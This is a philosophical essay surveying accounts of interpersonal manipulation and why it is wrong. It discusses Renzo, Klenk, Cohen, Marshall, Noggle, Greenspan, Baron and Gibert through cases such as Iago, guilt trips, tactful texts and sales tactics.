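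Some people seem to manipulate without realising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who makes her relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents when she feels they don't pay her enough attention. Manne thinks Joan can be manipulating them even if she never consciously intends this. Renzo would have to say either that her intention is unconscious or that she isn't manipulating anyone, and so would Gorin, because he uses the word "deliberately". Klenk requires only that Joan not choose her presents for what they show her relatives about their reasons. But she must still be trying to influence them in some way, or any thoughtless present that made someone feel guilty would count as manipulation.

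Requiring less of the manipulator makes it harder to say what the target can complain about. Klenk acknowledges that we learn a lot from his account about the manipulator and almost nothing about the person manipulated. He therefore adds an account of manipulated *behaviour*, which he defines as behaviour that an injustice explains in the right way. Othello's behaviour is manipulated because Iago's negligence about Othello's reasons is an injustice and explains what Othello did. If a bad dream had made Othello suspect Desdemona instead, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated.

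This gives Othello a complaint, but it assumes that people owe it to each other to choose methods of influence because they reveal reasons. Klenk mentions flirting and sulking as possible counterexamples, and replies that an injustice needn't be serious. It is still hard to believe that a man who flirts at a party does someone even a small injustice. Renzo can at least explain why interfering with a person's reasoning wrongs her, because he thinks it uses her capacity to reason as a means. Klenk needs a similar explanation, and Hill's idea that we should try to reason with people might provide one.

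### Which reasons count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accounts of this kind are difficult to evaluate until we know which reasons they are about. These could be the reasons the target believes she has, those that come from her own interests and values, or those that really apply to her, including moral reasons she doesn't recognise.

Renzo can't mean only the reasons that the target believes she has. Bianca believes, on overwhelming evidence, that she must kill Clint to save many innocent people, and she acts on that belief. If we judge her by her own beliefs, she has responded to her reasons perfectly and Al hasn't made her fall short. To say that he has, we must appeal to the fact that Clint is innocent.

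Renzo also does not seem to mean only the reasons that come from the target's own values. In a footnote, Renzo says that a person can be manipulated into doing what she has reason to do, and gives the example of police who manipulate a kidnapper into releasing hostages. The kidnapper may care only about the ransom. If he still has reason to let the hostages go, it is probably because keeping them is wrong, whether or not he thinks so.

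If moral reasons of this kind count, then an interrogator who flatters a terrorist into revealing where her bomb is has led her to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The interrogator has manipulated her, but her complaint is much weaker than Othello's. This may help explain why people worry so little about manipulating someone who is about to commit a terrible crime.

But the reasons that really apply can't settle every case either. Suppose Al invents the evidence against Clint and, by coincidence, Clint *is* about to set off a bomb. Bianca then does what she has reason to do, and she does it to save lives, which is the right reason. Al has still tried to manipulate her, because he *thought* Clint was innocent and set out to mislead her. So Renzo's account needs one standard for whether Bianca falls short, which depends on the facts, and another for whether Al is trying to make her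 fall short, which depends on what he believes the facts are.

Gorin's description of Carlos also points to the influencer's beliefs, since the test is whether Carlos would have praised Lucinda if he had *believed* her work was bad, whether or not it was. Klenk's word "reveal" suggests that the reasons must be real, since nobody can reveal what isn't there. But Klenk judges influencers by why they chose their method, so someone who sincerely tries to show another person a reason that doesn't exist is mistaken but not careless in his sense. All three accounts therefore seem to share Noggle's verdict that a sincere racist who spreads his own fears is not a manipulator. Anyone who rejects that verdict will want a standard that depends less on what the influencer believes.

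### Pressure that the target can see

None of these accounts requires manipulation to be hidden, so they should be able to explain open pressure. The father who wants his daughter to visit him is a fairly easy case, because people can feel guilty even when they know someone is trying to make them feel that way. On Renzo's account, if his remark about raising her makes her feel guiltier than the facts justify, he has interfered with her response to her reasons, even though she knows what he is doing.

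Suppose instead that she ignores the remark and decides to go because her father is old and she would regret not seeing him. Renzo could say that her father tried to manipulate her and failed. Klenk's distinction between manipulative and manipulated behaviour gives a similar result. The father's remark was manipulative if he chose it because it would sting, but the sting doesn't explain her visit. For Gorin, we need to know whether the father would have said the same thing if she had visited him the month before. If so, his reproach doesn't track whether she has neglected him.

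Nagging is harder for Renzo's account to explain, as it is for the trickery view. Parents who buy their nagging teenager a phone to get some peace may be responding correctly to a new reason he has given them. Renzo discusses a much more serious case with the same structure, in which an army places civilians in front of its soldiers, giving its enemies a real reason not to shoot. He calls this manipulating the *circumstances*, doubts that it is the same kind of thing as misleading people about their reasons, and leaves it out of his account.

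This account can still explain why some nagging is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Michael Cholbi's suggestion that manipulation can wear down a person's resistance to temptation, so that she forms intentions that don't reflect her considered values. Parents who are too tired to stick to what they think best fall short, and the teenager may be counting on that. But then whether the teenager is manipulating them depends on how they come to give in, even though his nagging may be exactly the same either way.

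Gorin and Klenk don't have this problem. The teenager nags because it works, and he would nag whether or not he had a good reason to want a phone. But a mugger also chooses his threat because it works, and he would make it whether or not his victim had any other reason to give him money. Unless Gorin and Klenk exclude coercion separately, they have to say that the mugger manipulates his victim too.

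One of Klenk's examples falls between nagging and mugging. Mark is a terrible cook and takes rejection badly. He tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Klenk considers this a paradigm of manipulation, and most people would probably agree. If Mark is bluffing, Renzo can say that Mark has misled Carola about her reasons. If Mark means it, she has a very good reason to eat, and she responds to it correctly by eating. Her complaint is that Mark gave her that reason at all, and she would have the same complaint however well she reasoned.

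## Whether manipulation can be respectful

Carola has good reason to complain about Mark's threat, but people also work on each other's feelings in small ways all day, and hardly anyone minds. Shlomo Cohen, a philosopher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, thinks a theory of manipulation must take this seriously. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), he describes manipulation as a "lubricant" of social frictions and denies that it is inherently disrespectful.

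Cohen's opening chapter, *An Elusive Concept* (2025), describes an ordinary morning. Your small daughter won't change out of her pyjamas, so you tell her that if she can dress faster than you, she must be a real grown-up. This makes you late, so you text a colleague who is quick to feel slighted and exaggerate the cause of the delay. On the stairs you give your grumpy landlord a big smile because you need to stay on good terms with him. Cohen counts all of this as manipulation. If he is right, most manipulation is too trivial to be bad, and Iago is not a typical manipulator.

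### Seeing people as machines

Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept rather than defining it, so an act can count as manipulation by meeting only some of his ten criteria. Four are about the influencer: what he intends, how strongly he intends it, whether he acts for his own sake, and whether the target is a pawn in a larger plan. Another four are about his method: whether he gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts her rational control, or hides what he is doing. The last two are the effect on the target and how little influence people would normally expect in that situation.

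The more of these criteria an act meets, the closer it is to a typical case. Iago meets nearly all of them. The father's guilt trip to get his daughter to visit meets several, although he hides nothing. The smile for the landlord meets perhaps two or three.

But Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that people perceive manipulation without first going through a list. Reasoning with someone nearly always involves other kinds of influence too, such as tone and timing. As the details change, an influence that nobody would have remarked on crosses a threshold, and we begin to see the influencer as someone operating a machine. Cohen calls this "mechanification". He thinks manipulation is a conceptual metaphor, a way of understanding one thing in terms of another, as when we talk about spending or saving time. On his view, when the daughter says that her father pushed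 her buttons, she couldn't have made the same complaint literally, because the comparison with a machine is part of what "manipulation" means.

In Cohen's example, a passer-by asks a grumpy man whether the street leads to the market. The man knows the answer but says he has no idea, because he doesn't want a conversation. Cohen thinks the man has lied to the passer-by without manipulating him. The man gave no thought to how the passer-by's mind works and gave him no role in any plan. The man was also rude, so a person can treat someone disrespectfully, and even deceive him, without manipulating him.

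A problem with relying on perception is that people see the same influence differently. The father may think he is just telling his daughter how he feels, while she thinks he is playing on her feelings. If manipulation is whatever people perceive as manipulation, it is hard to say that either of them is mistaken. Yet when someone denies that he is manipulating us, we often think he is wrong.

### Caring about the person one operates

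Like Wood, Cohen wants a concept of manipulation that doesn't already imply wrongness. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) rejects the suggestion that manipulating a person, if it means treating her as if she were a machine, is disrespectful in the same way as treating her as an object.

One of his examples from earlier in the book shows why someone might agree with him. Your friend can't decide between two options. You know her well enough to see that she will eventually choose the first, which is clearly better by her own standards, and is only putting it off. The first option may not be available for long, so you hurry and pester her until she shouts that she'll take it. You pushed her as you would push a stuck door, but unlike with a door, you did it because you cared about what she wanted.

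A defender of the tool charge can reply that caring about what someone wants doesn't guarantee that you treat her properly. The man who frightens his friend into staying away from her abusive partner also cares about what she wants, yet she can still object to his method. Your indecisive friend might have preferred that you simply tell her that she always does this and that the offer closes on Friday.

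The example does show that a manipulator needn't regard his target as a mere tool, the way Parfit's gangster regards the barista. But the argument from Mills and Hill doesn't depend on his attitude toward her, because it concerns only how he chooses what to say.

### Reasoning with a little help

Cohen next attacks the contrast between respectful influence through rational persuasion and disrespectful influence through "soft power". He agrees that treating people as rational is important, but thinks that doing so can involve soft power. Even the plainest speech has a tone of voice. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, depending on the tone.

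Another of Cohen's examples fits this argument well. Michael and Rachel are looking for jobs in a field that has few of them. Michael has decided to take a master's degree until the market improves. He thinks Rachel should do the same, and gives her his reasons, which are excellent. But he has noticed that she feels compelled to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps a straight face and sounds unenthusiastic to stop her guessing that he plans to do it himself. Cohen considers this manipulative, although Michael gives Rachel good reasons and hides his plan only so that she will listen to them.

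One could reply that Michael isn't manipulating Rachel, or hardly is. The arguments he gives her are the ones that convinced him, so he doesn't choose them only for their effect. He does choose his tone for its effect, but that tone removes an obstacle to her thinking about the arguments. Rachel might still feel that he had handled her. If so, it is because he concealed that he was about to take his own advice, which she would have found interesting.

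Cohen also thinks that well-adjusted people let others sway them now and then, even when this doesn't seem quite rational, because they know they can be wrong and that others may see things without being able to explain them at the moment. If that is right, a friend who says "Oh, just come" may be treating you as a sensible person who knows when to trust friends. It is less clear that it is acceptable for him to take advantage of your willingness to trust him.

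### Play

Cohen's third argument is that respect doesn't always require treating someone as rational. His main evidence is play, such as a race to get dressed. You could explain to your daughter why people don't go out in pyjamas, but a race is more fun for both of you, and it would be strange to call it an insult.

Manipulation can be a form of play for adults too. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, an essay otherwise severe about well-meant manipulation, gives the example of horror films. Filmmakers use camera tricks and suspenseful music to frighten the audience without giving it any reason to be frightened. Nobody complains, because the audience has paid to be frightened this way.

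One could therefore reply to Cohen that play is respectful because the players accept it. When someone buys a ticket for a horror film, we treat her as rational by respecting her decision to see it, even if nothing in the film appeals to her reason. Cohen says something similar about a couple on a bad date. They realise they aren't suited and fill the time by explaining abstract ideas to each other, without taking much care over the arguments. Each goes home with a couple of badly supported beliefs. Cohen says neither has manipulated the other, because both implicitly accepted that this might happen. If acceptance can stop bad arguments from being manipulation, perhaps it can also stop play from being manipulation.

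But your daughter hasn't accepted anything, since she doesn't know that the race is a way of getting her out of the door. This is acceptable partly because of her age. Your husband might find the same thing funny if he saw what you were up to, but patronising if he found out later.

### Politeness and privacy

Finally, Cohen argues that people often *need* manipulation in order to show each other respect, because it helps them to be polite and to protect privacy. In the text to your colleague, you exaggerate out of politeness, because you don't want her to think her time doesn't matter to you. To see how manipulation protects privacy, suppose a man at work asks a woman whether she plans to have children. She doesn't want to tell him, and saying so would embarrass them both. She knows he can't resist talking about his boat, so she asks him about it.

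She plays on one of his weaknesses and hides her purpose, but he would surely prefer this to a snub. Your colleague is less certain to accept such treatment. She might be glad that you took trouble over her feelings, or annoyed that you think she needs careful handling.

The other reply is that none of this is manipulation, and Cohen says the same about similar cases. He denies that smiling at a clerk, patting a colleague on the shoulder or dressing up for a job interview, which he calls just dressing appropriately, is normally manipulative. Yet the ordinary morning he describes as "one manipulation after another" includes choosing clothes to impress people you might work with and smiling at the landlord. He can say that the context makes the difference, and a cluster view allows for borderline cases. But a critic can then accept that these influences are respectful and doubt that they are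 manipulative.

Cohen also argues, in the forthcoming article *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because no relevant wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, has to be present in every case. That isn't enough to establish the conclusion, since every case might still be wrong in *some* respect, one because it involves deception and another because it involves exploitation. To rule this out, Cohen needs at least one clear case of manipulation that has nothing wrong with it. The woman who asks about the boat is a good candidate, because she certainly got into her colleague's head and did so on purpose.

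### When honest persuasion is disrespectful

Cohen argues that manipulation can be respectful, while Colin Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that even an honest attempt to change someone's mind may not be. Marshall is writing about beliefs that people keep largely for personal reasons, such as staying on good terms with their friends or thinking well of themselves. In an example he borrows from Dan Kahan, who studies how people form beliefs about science, an ordinary person's beliefs about climate change won't affect the climate, but she could lose a great deal by disagreeing with everyone she knows. Marshall adds that people tend to be proud of their political beliefs and to see them as evidence that they reason well. He cites psychological research for these claims but treats them as assumptions, acknowledging that many findings in the field have failed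 to replicate.

Suppose Ann wants to convince her neighbour Bob that climate change is serious. Bob doubts it, and so do all his friends. Marshall thinks Ann has three options.

Ann can give Bob the evidence and ignore what he would lose by changing his mind. Marshall calls this insensitive. Keeping the belief helps Bob keep his friends, which is a perfectly good aim, and Ann is interfering with it. The problem remains even though Bob could find other friends. Similarly, if I am about to put cardamom in my soup, you shouldn't throw the cardamom away just because soup can be tasty without it.

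Ann can instead tell Bob that he only believes this to fit in. That is uncivil even if true, because it attacks his pride in his own judgment. Marshall compares it to telling someone who is pleased with his clothes that he is just cheap.

Or she can take Bob's personal reasons into account without mentioning them, which Marshall considers manipulation. His example comes from experiments by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. Canvassers went door to door trying to reduce prejudice against transgender people and undocumented immigrants. In one method, they asked voters to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to relate it to what transgender people go through. They listened without criticising, so the voters wouldn't feel threatened. The conversations usually took about ten minutes and shifted opinion by several percentage points for several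 months.

Marshall accepts that this method may be justified, since it protects vulnerable people and may even correct the voters' biases. But the canvassers seem open-minded when they aren't, and they don't tell voters about their training. They also treat voters as psychological subjects rather than fellow reasoners. Marshall thinks these two features together make the method prima facie disrespectful.

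Fully informed consent could remove the disrespect, whereas preventing serious harm might only outweigh it, so the persuader may still owe the other person an apology. Not every invitation counts as full consent. In another of his examples, your cousin is about to drive to a white supremacist convention and dares you to stop him. You may be right to hide his keys, but he hasn't quite agreed to it.

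Marshall's objection to simply giving Bob the evidence is the least convincing part of this argument. Bob is proud of following the evidence, so he has little reason to complain if Ann shows him some. Marshall also counts any activity with an aim, even scratching an itch, as an exercise of agency that deserves respect. On a view that broad, opening a hot dog stand opposite someone else's is presumptively disrespectful to that person. Marshall can say that something usually defeats the presumption in such cases. But if the presumption arises so easily, we can't learn much from it about what people owe each other.

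His objection to the canvassers is more worrying for Cohen, because what they do looks like tact. They don't criticise, and they take care not to hurt the voter's pride. In a footnote, Marshall says that a teacher may also create a pleasant classroom because she knows what her students' beliefs mean to them, provided she isn't using it to give them particular beliefs. But the canvassers are tactful *in order to* change the voter's mind. Marshall contrasts them with Daryl Davis, a blues musician who got to know a Ku Klux Klan leader because he wanted to understand the man's racism. They talked for years, and the man eventually left the Klan, but Davis hadn't set out to make him leave.

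### Good deeds that nobody asked for

The heroine of the French film *Amélie* secretly sets out to make people happy. She arranges a romance and convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* calls this creepy. Amélie means well, and most of the results are pleasant, but the people she manipulates would have a fair complaint if they found out.

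The essay explains this partly through a theory of well-being, the "veto power view". On this view, love, pleasure and other good things benefit a person only if she is willing to have them. She can be willing to have something but not to get it in a particular way. For example, someone who is looking for love may not want her friends to arrange it by seating her next to a suitable man at dinner. If she doesn't want their help, they can't benefit her by giving it, so there is no benefit to weigh against the manipulation.

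It is hard to believe that this holds for every good thing. A teenager whose parents drag him to a concert may love it, and it would be odd to say that the evening did him no good. The essay's answer is that the experience changed what he wanted, and therefore what was good for him, so his parents didn't benefit him as he was before. Even if we accept that, the theory mainly explains why Amélie's efforts are pointless, and pointless efforts need not wrong anyone.

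The essay relies more on Amélie's attitude to explain why her manipulation is wrong. She treats people as playthings and arranges their lives like a film director. Marshall quotes Buss's similar description of a seducer who treats a woman as "a character in his plot". Amélie's attitude also explains why her kindness isn't much of a defence, since she can give people happy endings while still treating them as playthings.

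But the essay doesn't condemn everyone who tries to change how someone else feels. People cheer each other up, calm each other down and throw surprise parties. When you do this for someone, according to the essay, she is open to being moved by you, and you pay attention to whether she still is. If you tell jokes to a sad friend, you will stop if you see that she wants to be left alone. Amélie barely knows the people she helps, so she has no grounds for assuming that they would welcome her influence.

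A person's openness to being influenced comes in degrees and is easy to misjudge. Someone who has just lost his job may not want anyone to cheer him up, but may be grateful an hour later that a friend did. Openness is therefore a poor test of whether the friend succeeded in being respectful, though it is a better test of whether he was trying to be.

### Guilt trips and tact

A respect-based account should be able to condemn the father's guilt trip without also condemning the text to a touchy colleague. This is difficult because in both cases someone chooses words for their effect on another person's feelings, and the text is the more deceptive of the two. The intention to benefit the other person doesn't reliably separate tact from guilt trips either. The smile for the landlord is selfish but harmless, and a father might use guilt to get his daughter to visit her dying mother because he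 thinks she will regret not going.

Perhaps some conventions can make manipulation respectful, but being customary isn't enough. An abstract in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) defends a right to mental integrity, which protects people from interference with their minds unless consent or "morally authoritative social conventions" authorise it. Everyone knows that people soften bad news and pretend to be cheerful, and we rely on them to do it. But in some families guilt trips are customary too. Saying that politeness is a morally authoritative convention and that this family habit isn't doesn't explain why they differ.

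Marshall's remark about the teacher is more helpful. Tact usually leaves the other person's decisions alone. Your colleague may feel better about your lateness, but you aren't using her mood to influence a decision. The father is trying to settle how his daughter will spend a week of her own time. If we owe it to people to reason with them when we try to influence *their decisions*, then he owes her reasons, and you don't owe your colleague a frank account of the pyjamas.

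On this account, some tact is wrong. If you are late every week and word your texts so that your colleague won't ask to work with someone else, you are using tact to keep her from a decision that is hers, and it seems right to object to that.

Some appeals to guilt are also acceptable, because the guilt is deserved. But Cohen points out that rubbing in even deserved guilt can be manipulative, and that societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, for what, and for how long. A good sign that the father isn't manipulating his daughter is that he stops once she has understood him. If she sees that she has neglected him and still decides not to come, honest reproach can achieve nothing more. If he then brings up the thankless years, he does so because she hasn't given in. He might reply, following Cohen, that a sensible person sometimes lets her family sway her. But that only gives her a reason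 to listen to him, and doesn't justify exploiting her willingness to listen.

This account partly agrees with Cohen's view. If tact is manipulation, then some manipulation is respectful, and manipulation is at most prima facie wrong. Anyone who holds that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong must deny that tact is manipulation, which is easier for the smile than for the question about the boat.

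Your indecisive friend remains a hard case. The choice was hers, and your pestering gave her no reason to choose either way. We could say that you wronged her slightly, although she may well thank you for it. Or we could say that she had already made up her mind, so you took no decision from her. But the man who frightens his friend into staying away from her abusive partner could make the same claim about her.

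## Other explanations of the wrong: mistakes, unfair terms, character, rights and welfare

If respect doesn't settle whether you wronged your indecisive friend by pestering her, another explanation might. Perhaps pestering is objectionable only if it makes her choose badly, or only if friends aren't entitled to that much influence over each other's decisions. Philosophers have developed both ideas and several others, some of which can explain cases that are difficult for the charge of treating someone as a tool.

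### Causing mistakes

In a 2025 book, Noggle turns his earlier trickery view into what he calls the Mistake Account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Othello makes a mistake when he believes Iago's story. A person also makes a mistake when she chooses *akratically*, or from weakness of will, doing one thing while believing she has more reason to do another. Noggle thinks that trickery makes people think or feel mistakenly, and that pressure makes them choose akratically. If he is right, we call both "manipulation" because both lead people into mistakes.

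In 1996, Noggle used weakness of will to explain temptation. A person may think she has most reason to keep fasting, and have some desire to do so, but have a stronger desire to eat. The 2025 account extends this idea to nagging. Parents too tired to stick to what they think best give in to the prospect of immediate relief, much as a hungry person gives in to food.

The account works best for Wilson, the recovering alcoholic whose rival Adams openly tempts her to drink. She drinks even though she presumably thinks she shouldn't, and Noggle can explain exactly what is wrong with her choice.

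Other people give in to pressure without any weakness of will. Carola may be right to eat Mark's lunch when he threatens to hurt himself, and parents may be right to give in about a phone to get some peace. Noggle would have to say either that these people have misjudged their situation or that nobody has manipulated them. In his encyclopedia entry, he says it remains to be seen whether his claim about pressure will convince people.

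According to Noggle, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, and a mistake can be bad without doing any harm. Few people would want to be wrong about whether their friends like them, even if they never found out. The explanation therefore covers some paternalistic manipulation. The surgeon's patient has made a mistake even if the operation goes well, because the surgeon's way of stating the odds swayed the decision when it should have carried no weight.

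But Othello could have misread the handkerchief without Iago's help. His mistake would have been just as bad, but nobody would have wronged him. The encyclopedia raises the similar worry that the badness of a mistake may not explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation. Noggle could answer that it is wrong to cause bad things to happen to people on purpose. That gives Othello a complaint against Iago, but the size of the complaint then depends on how bad the mistake is. A woman might be furious to learn that a friend has been steering her for years by inducing trivial mistakes that did her no harm. Her anger makes more sense as a response to how he has treated her than to the mistakes themselves.

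The Mistake Account can easily be combined with an explanation based on respect. The account would describe what a manipulator does, and respect would explain why he shouldn't do it to a person who is trying to think and choose well. Noggle himself said in 1996 that an ethics of treating persons as ends should include an account of manipulative action. The two explanations compete only if the badness of mistakes has to explain everything wrong with manipulation. Cohen would reject both, since he denies that manipulation is inherently bad, even in a sense that falls short of wrongness.

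### Unfair terms

Greenspan compares manipulation to price-fixing. A manipulator exploits people's habit of accommodating each other, and so gets more than his fair share of power over someone else's choice. In Greenspan's view, the person he manipulates can complain that he has set up unfair terms of social exchange.

Her explanation works well for a boss who describes every unpleasant job he assigns as an alternative to a worse one. One of Greenspan's students reported a version in which employees also had to talk as if they had volunteered. The employees can see what the boss is doing, and they may be making no mistake in going along. But they have to treat him as a benefactor while he assigns them unpleasant work, which makes it very hard to discuss openly who should do what. He manipulates them by making his terms hard to challenge, even though some of those terms might be reasonable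 if he stated them and others might be bullying.

In another of Greenspan's examples, a university department is deciding whether to give a woman tenure, and her colleagues don't want to be the ones who criticise her. They put another woman, who is known for her high academic standards, in charge of the committee. The chair may know exactly why they chose her, agree with them about the candidate and be proud of her standards, and still resent being used as a puppet.

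If fairness is what matters, the same behaviour can be wrong in one relationship and innocent in another, as when we give friends some licence to cheer us up. Greenspan also allows for manipulation that compensates for existing unfairness. An employee might let her boss think that a good idea was his own, because he would never consider it if he knew it was hers. He has denied her a fair hearing, so he has little ground to complain that she got one by flattering him. On a strict method reading of the tool charge, she would still be acting wrongly, which seems too harsh.

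It is less clear what counts as a fair share of power over another person's choices. Suppose a husband and wife play on each other's guilt equally often and with equal success. Neither has more power, but each still seems to have a complaint, and the complaints don't cancel out. The idea of compensation also needs limits. Iago serves under Othello, who has promoted Cassio over him. Even if this was unfair, it gives Iago no excuse for what he does. Greenspan could reply that Iago takes far more than he was owed, but that would be an odd description of what he does to Othello.

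Greenspan treats respect as part of her own view. She describes a colleague who always asks for your agreement just before you have to teach a class, and who is so agitated that you become somewhat agitated too. You learn to put him off, but she thinks you still have a complaint, because he fails to respect you as a reasoning agent when he distracts you from thinking clearly. So respect helps explain why some terms are unfair, though what respect requires depends partly on the relationship. She also appeals to trust, for a practical reason. A manipulator may not care whether he respects your reasoning, but he usually needs your trust, which you can withdraw.

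Galletti also argues in *Etica della manipolazione* that a relational view explains why manipulation is prima facie unacceptable, and gives consequences, rights and character a supporting role.

### Steering people too much

Marcia Baron makes character central. In a 2003 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense. Aristotle thought that a virtue lies between two ways of going wrong, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. For Baron, the relevant virtue concerns whom to influence, how much, how, when and for what ends. Someone who lets a drunk guest drive home does too little to influence others, while a manipulative person does too much or does it in the wrong way.

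This is a good description of people who can't leave others alone. A husband might praise the coat he wants his wife to buy, sigh when she mentions an evening class, and get a headache whenever her friends are due. Each act is minor and might be innocent on its own, so someone who examined them one at a time could miss what is wrong with the marriage, which is that he is always steering her.

The husband may not know that he is being manipulative. In a 2014 paper, Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. He doesn't have to intend to lead anyone astray, or even be aware of his aim. Her view can therefore cover habitual manipulators, and perhaps young children, who often seem manipulative but may be too young to form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

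One difficulty is that people can influence others too much without manipulating them. The encyclopedia's examples are coercion and persistent, unwelcome rational argument. Another difficulty is explaining what makes manipulation wrong, since the wife's complaint is about what her husband does to her, and she could make the same complaint about a considerate man who did it once.

The word "reckless" raises a similar problem, because it implies that something is at risk. A reckless driver endangers lives, but we need to know what a reckless influencer endangers. If he risks getting his wife to decide for reasons that don't support her decision, or risks making decisions that are hers to make, then his vice is a settled disregard for what he owes her. In that case Baron's view fits with the respect-based one and adds an account of how disrespect can become a habit. Some virtue ethicists would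 say instead that the only standard is what a person of good character would do. That would make the view a real rival, but it wouldn't do much to explain why the wife has a grievance.

### Does manipulation have a wrong of its own?

On all these views, something about manipulation explains why it is wrong when it is wrong. The philosopher Sophie Gibert denies this in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023).

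In an introduction that appears in Soziopolis' listing of the journal issue, *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), Gibert says most philosophers think the wrong of manipulation is *basic*. This means that we can say what makes it wrong in non-moral terms, without mentioning any other wrong. Theft is probably not basic. To explain what is wrong with taking someone's bicycle, we have to mention that it belongs to her and that she has a right to keep it. The standard explanation of why manipulation is wrong refers only to its effects on a person's reasoning. Gibert calls this the Reasoning View and thinks it is false.

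Parmer's unpublished reply to Gibert, *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), sets out Gibert's argument in some detail. Gibert first considers the claim that manipulation is wrong because it influences people non-rationally. She thinks nobody has found a convincing way to separate rational from non-rational influence, and that the claim condemns far too much. Parmer agrees. The claim would make it hard to excuse even a man who puts on cologne before a date.

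A more careful version says that manipulation is wrong because it makes the target's reasoning *worse*. Gibert answers this with examples from work and play. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties. After seeing what a suit costs, he is willing to pay more for a tie than he would have been if he had seen the ties first. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, so that he will take risks and play badly. A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, because the jury will like him. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

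1. If manipulation is wrong because it makes people's reasoning worse, then it is at least pro tanto wrong to make someone's reasoning worse.
2. The saleswoman, the basketball player and the lawyer all make someone's reasoning worse.
3. None of them does anything even pro tanto wrong, as long as they don't do any substantial harm or infringe any other right.
4. So manipulation is not wrong because it makes people's reasoning worse.

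Gibert's own explanation, which she calls the Reductive View, is that manipulation is wrong if, only if and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by giving her more reasons, in a way that infringes one of her other rights against interference. For example, Gibert thinks a negotiator may play to a man's ego to get a better deal, but may not dredge up sensitive information about him to make him too ashamed to negotiate well. Both tactics make his reasoning worse, but only the second seems to infringe another right, such as his right to privacy.

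The Reductive View also explains well why people object more to the surgeon than to the saleswoman. Both influence a choice by how they present it. But a patient has a right to information that will help him decide whether to have the operation, whereas a customer has no right to see the ties first. On Gibert's view, we can understand the difference without deciding which of the two is manipulative.

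### Trash talk and respect

Strictly speaking, Gibert argues against people who explain the wrong of manipulation in non-moral terms, and respect is a moral notion. But Parmer points out that Gibert's examples are a problem for anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong by default, including someone who thinks it essentially fails to respect its target as an equal. The basketball player chooses her taunt only because it will work, so the argument that starts from Mills's remark about levers implies that she treats her opponent as an instrument and wrongs him. If she does nothing wrong, that argument needs revising.

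Parmer first questions whether these tactics are as innocent as Gibert thinks. People often criticise athletes for taunting, and rugby players can get a penalty for faking an injury. American judges may exclude even relevant evidence if there is a serious risk that it will mislead the jury. Some writers on business ethics think that negotiators shouldn't bluff or mislead each other. These examples show that many people want limits on manipulation in these settings, but Gibert needs only one clear case of innocent manipulation. Two friends who insult each other throughout a game, and would find it dull otherwise, seem to be such a case.

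Parmer's other reply is better. A boxer may knock his opponent out, but this doesn't show that there is no presumption against knocking people out. Each boxer has given up the complaint he would otherwise have had by taking part in an activity whose rules allow it. Perhaps basketball players give up their complaint about manipulation in the same way. On this reply, manipulation is prima facie wrong, but the presumption against it fails during the game. Gibert's examples then refute only the claim that manipulation is *always* pro tanto wrong.

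Gibert objects that if negotiators had given up their right not to have others make their reasoning worse, it would be acceptable to shame them with their past as well. She thinks it would be mysterious if they gave up that right only where the manipulation infringes no other right. Parmer's reply, that permissions normally work like this, seems to remove the mystery. If I let you into my house, I can't complain that you are trespassing, but I can still complain if you break down a door. Similarly, the man whose opponent brings up his past can complain about the invasion of his privacy, though not about manipulation as such.

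Another of Gibert's examples is easier to explain. A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. Gibert says that nobody owes him an apology afterwards, which suggests to her that manipulating him was not even pro tanto wrong. But Parmer observes that nobody owes him an apology for arresting him either, although locking people up is usually wrong. By taking hostages, he has forfeited his right not to be locked up.

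The appeal to rules and conventions works less well for the jurors. The court summoned them, so they didn't choose to take part, and they aren't competing with the lawyer. Parmer mentions the argument that letting lawyers fight for their clients produces more evidence overall. Even if it does, a benefit to the justice system doesn't show that the jurors have waived anything. The customer buying a tie may not know that he is in a contest either.

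A defender of the respect-based explanation could disagree with Gibert about the saleswoman. We would think a little better of her if she asked the customer what he had come for and took him to see it, which suggests that her sales technique is slightly wrong, though hardly worth complaining about. Gibert could reply that doing this would be unusually considerate, and that it isn't wrong to be less considerate than that. It is hard to settle the disagreement with such a minor example, and Gibert can't easily substitute a more serious one, because serious examples tend to involve harm or other rights.

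### Which other rights?

Gibert also needs to find another right for every clear case of wrongful manipulation. In one case she considers, Molly wants to date Tom, and her friend Sue is interested in him too. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert suggests that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert gives no general theory of rights against interference. He also thinks it would be extremely difficult to develop a theory that forbids misleading people but allows manipulating them.

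The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that Gibert should rely on rights that we have independent reason to believe in. A right against being misled probably qualifies, because we object to misleading statements that nobody would call manipulative, such as a grumpy man's false claim that he doesn't know the way to the market. But people whom Gibert considers innocent may also infringe this right. By showing the suits first, the saleswoman makes an expensive tie seem cheap, and like Molly, she says nothing false. If Molly infringes a right, Gibert needs to explain why the saleswoman doesn't.

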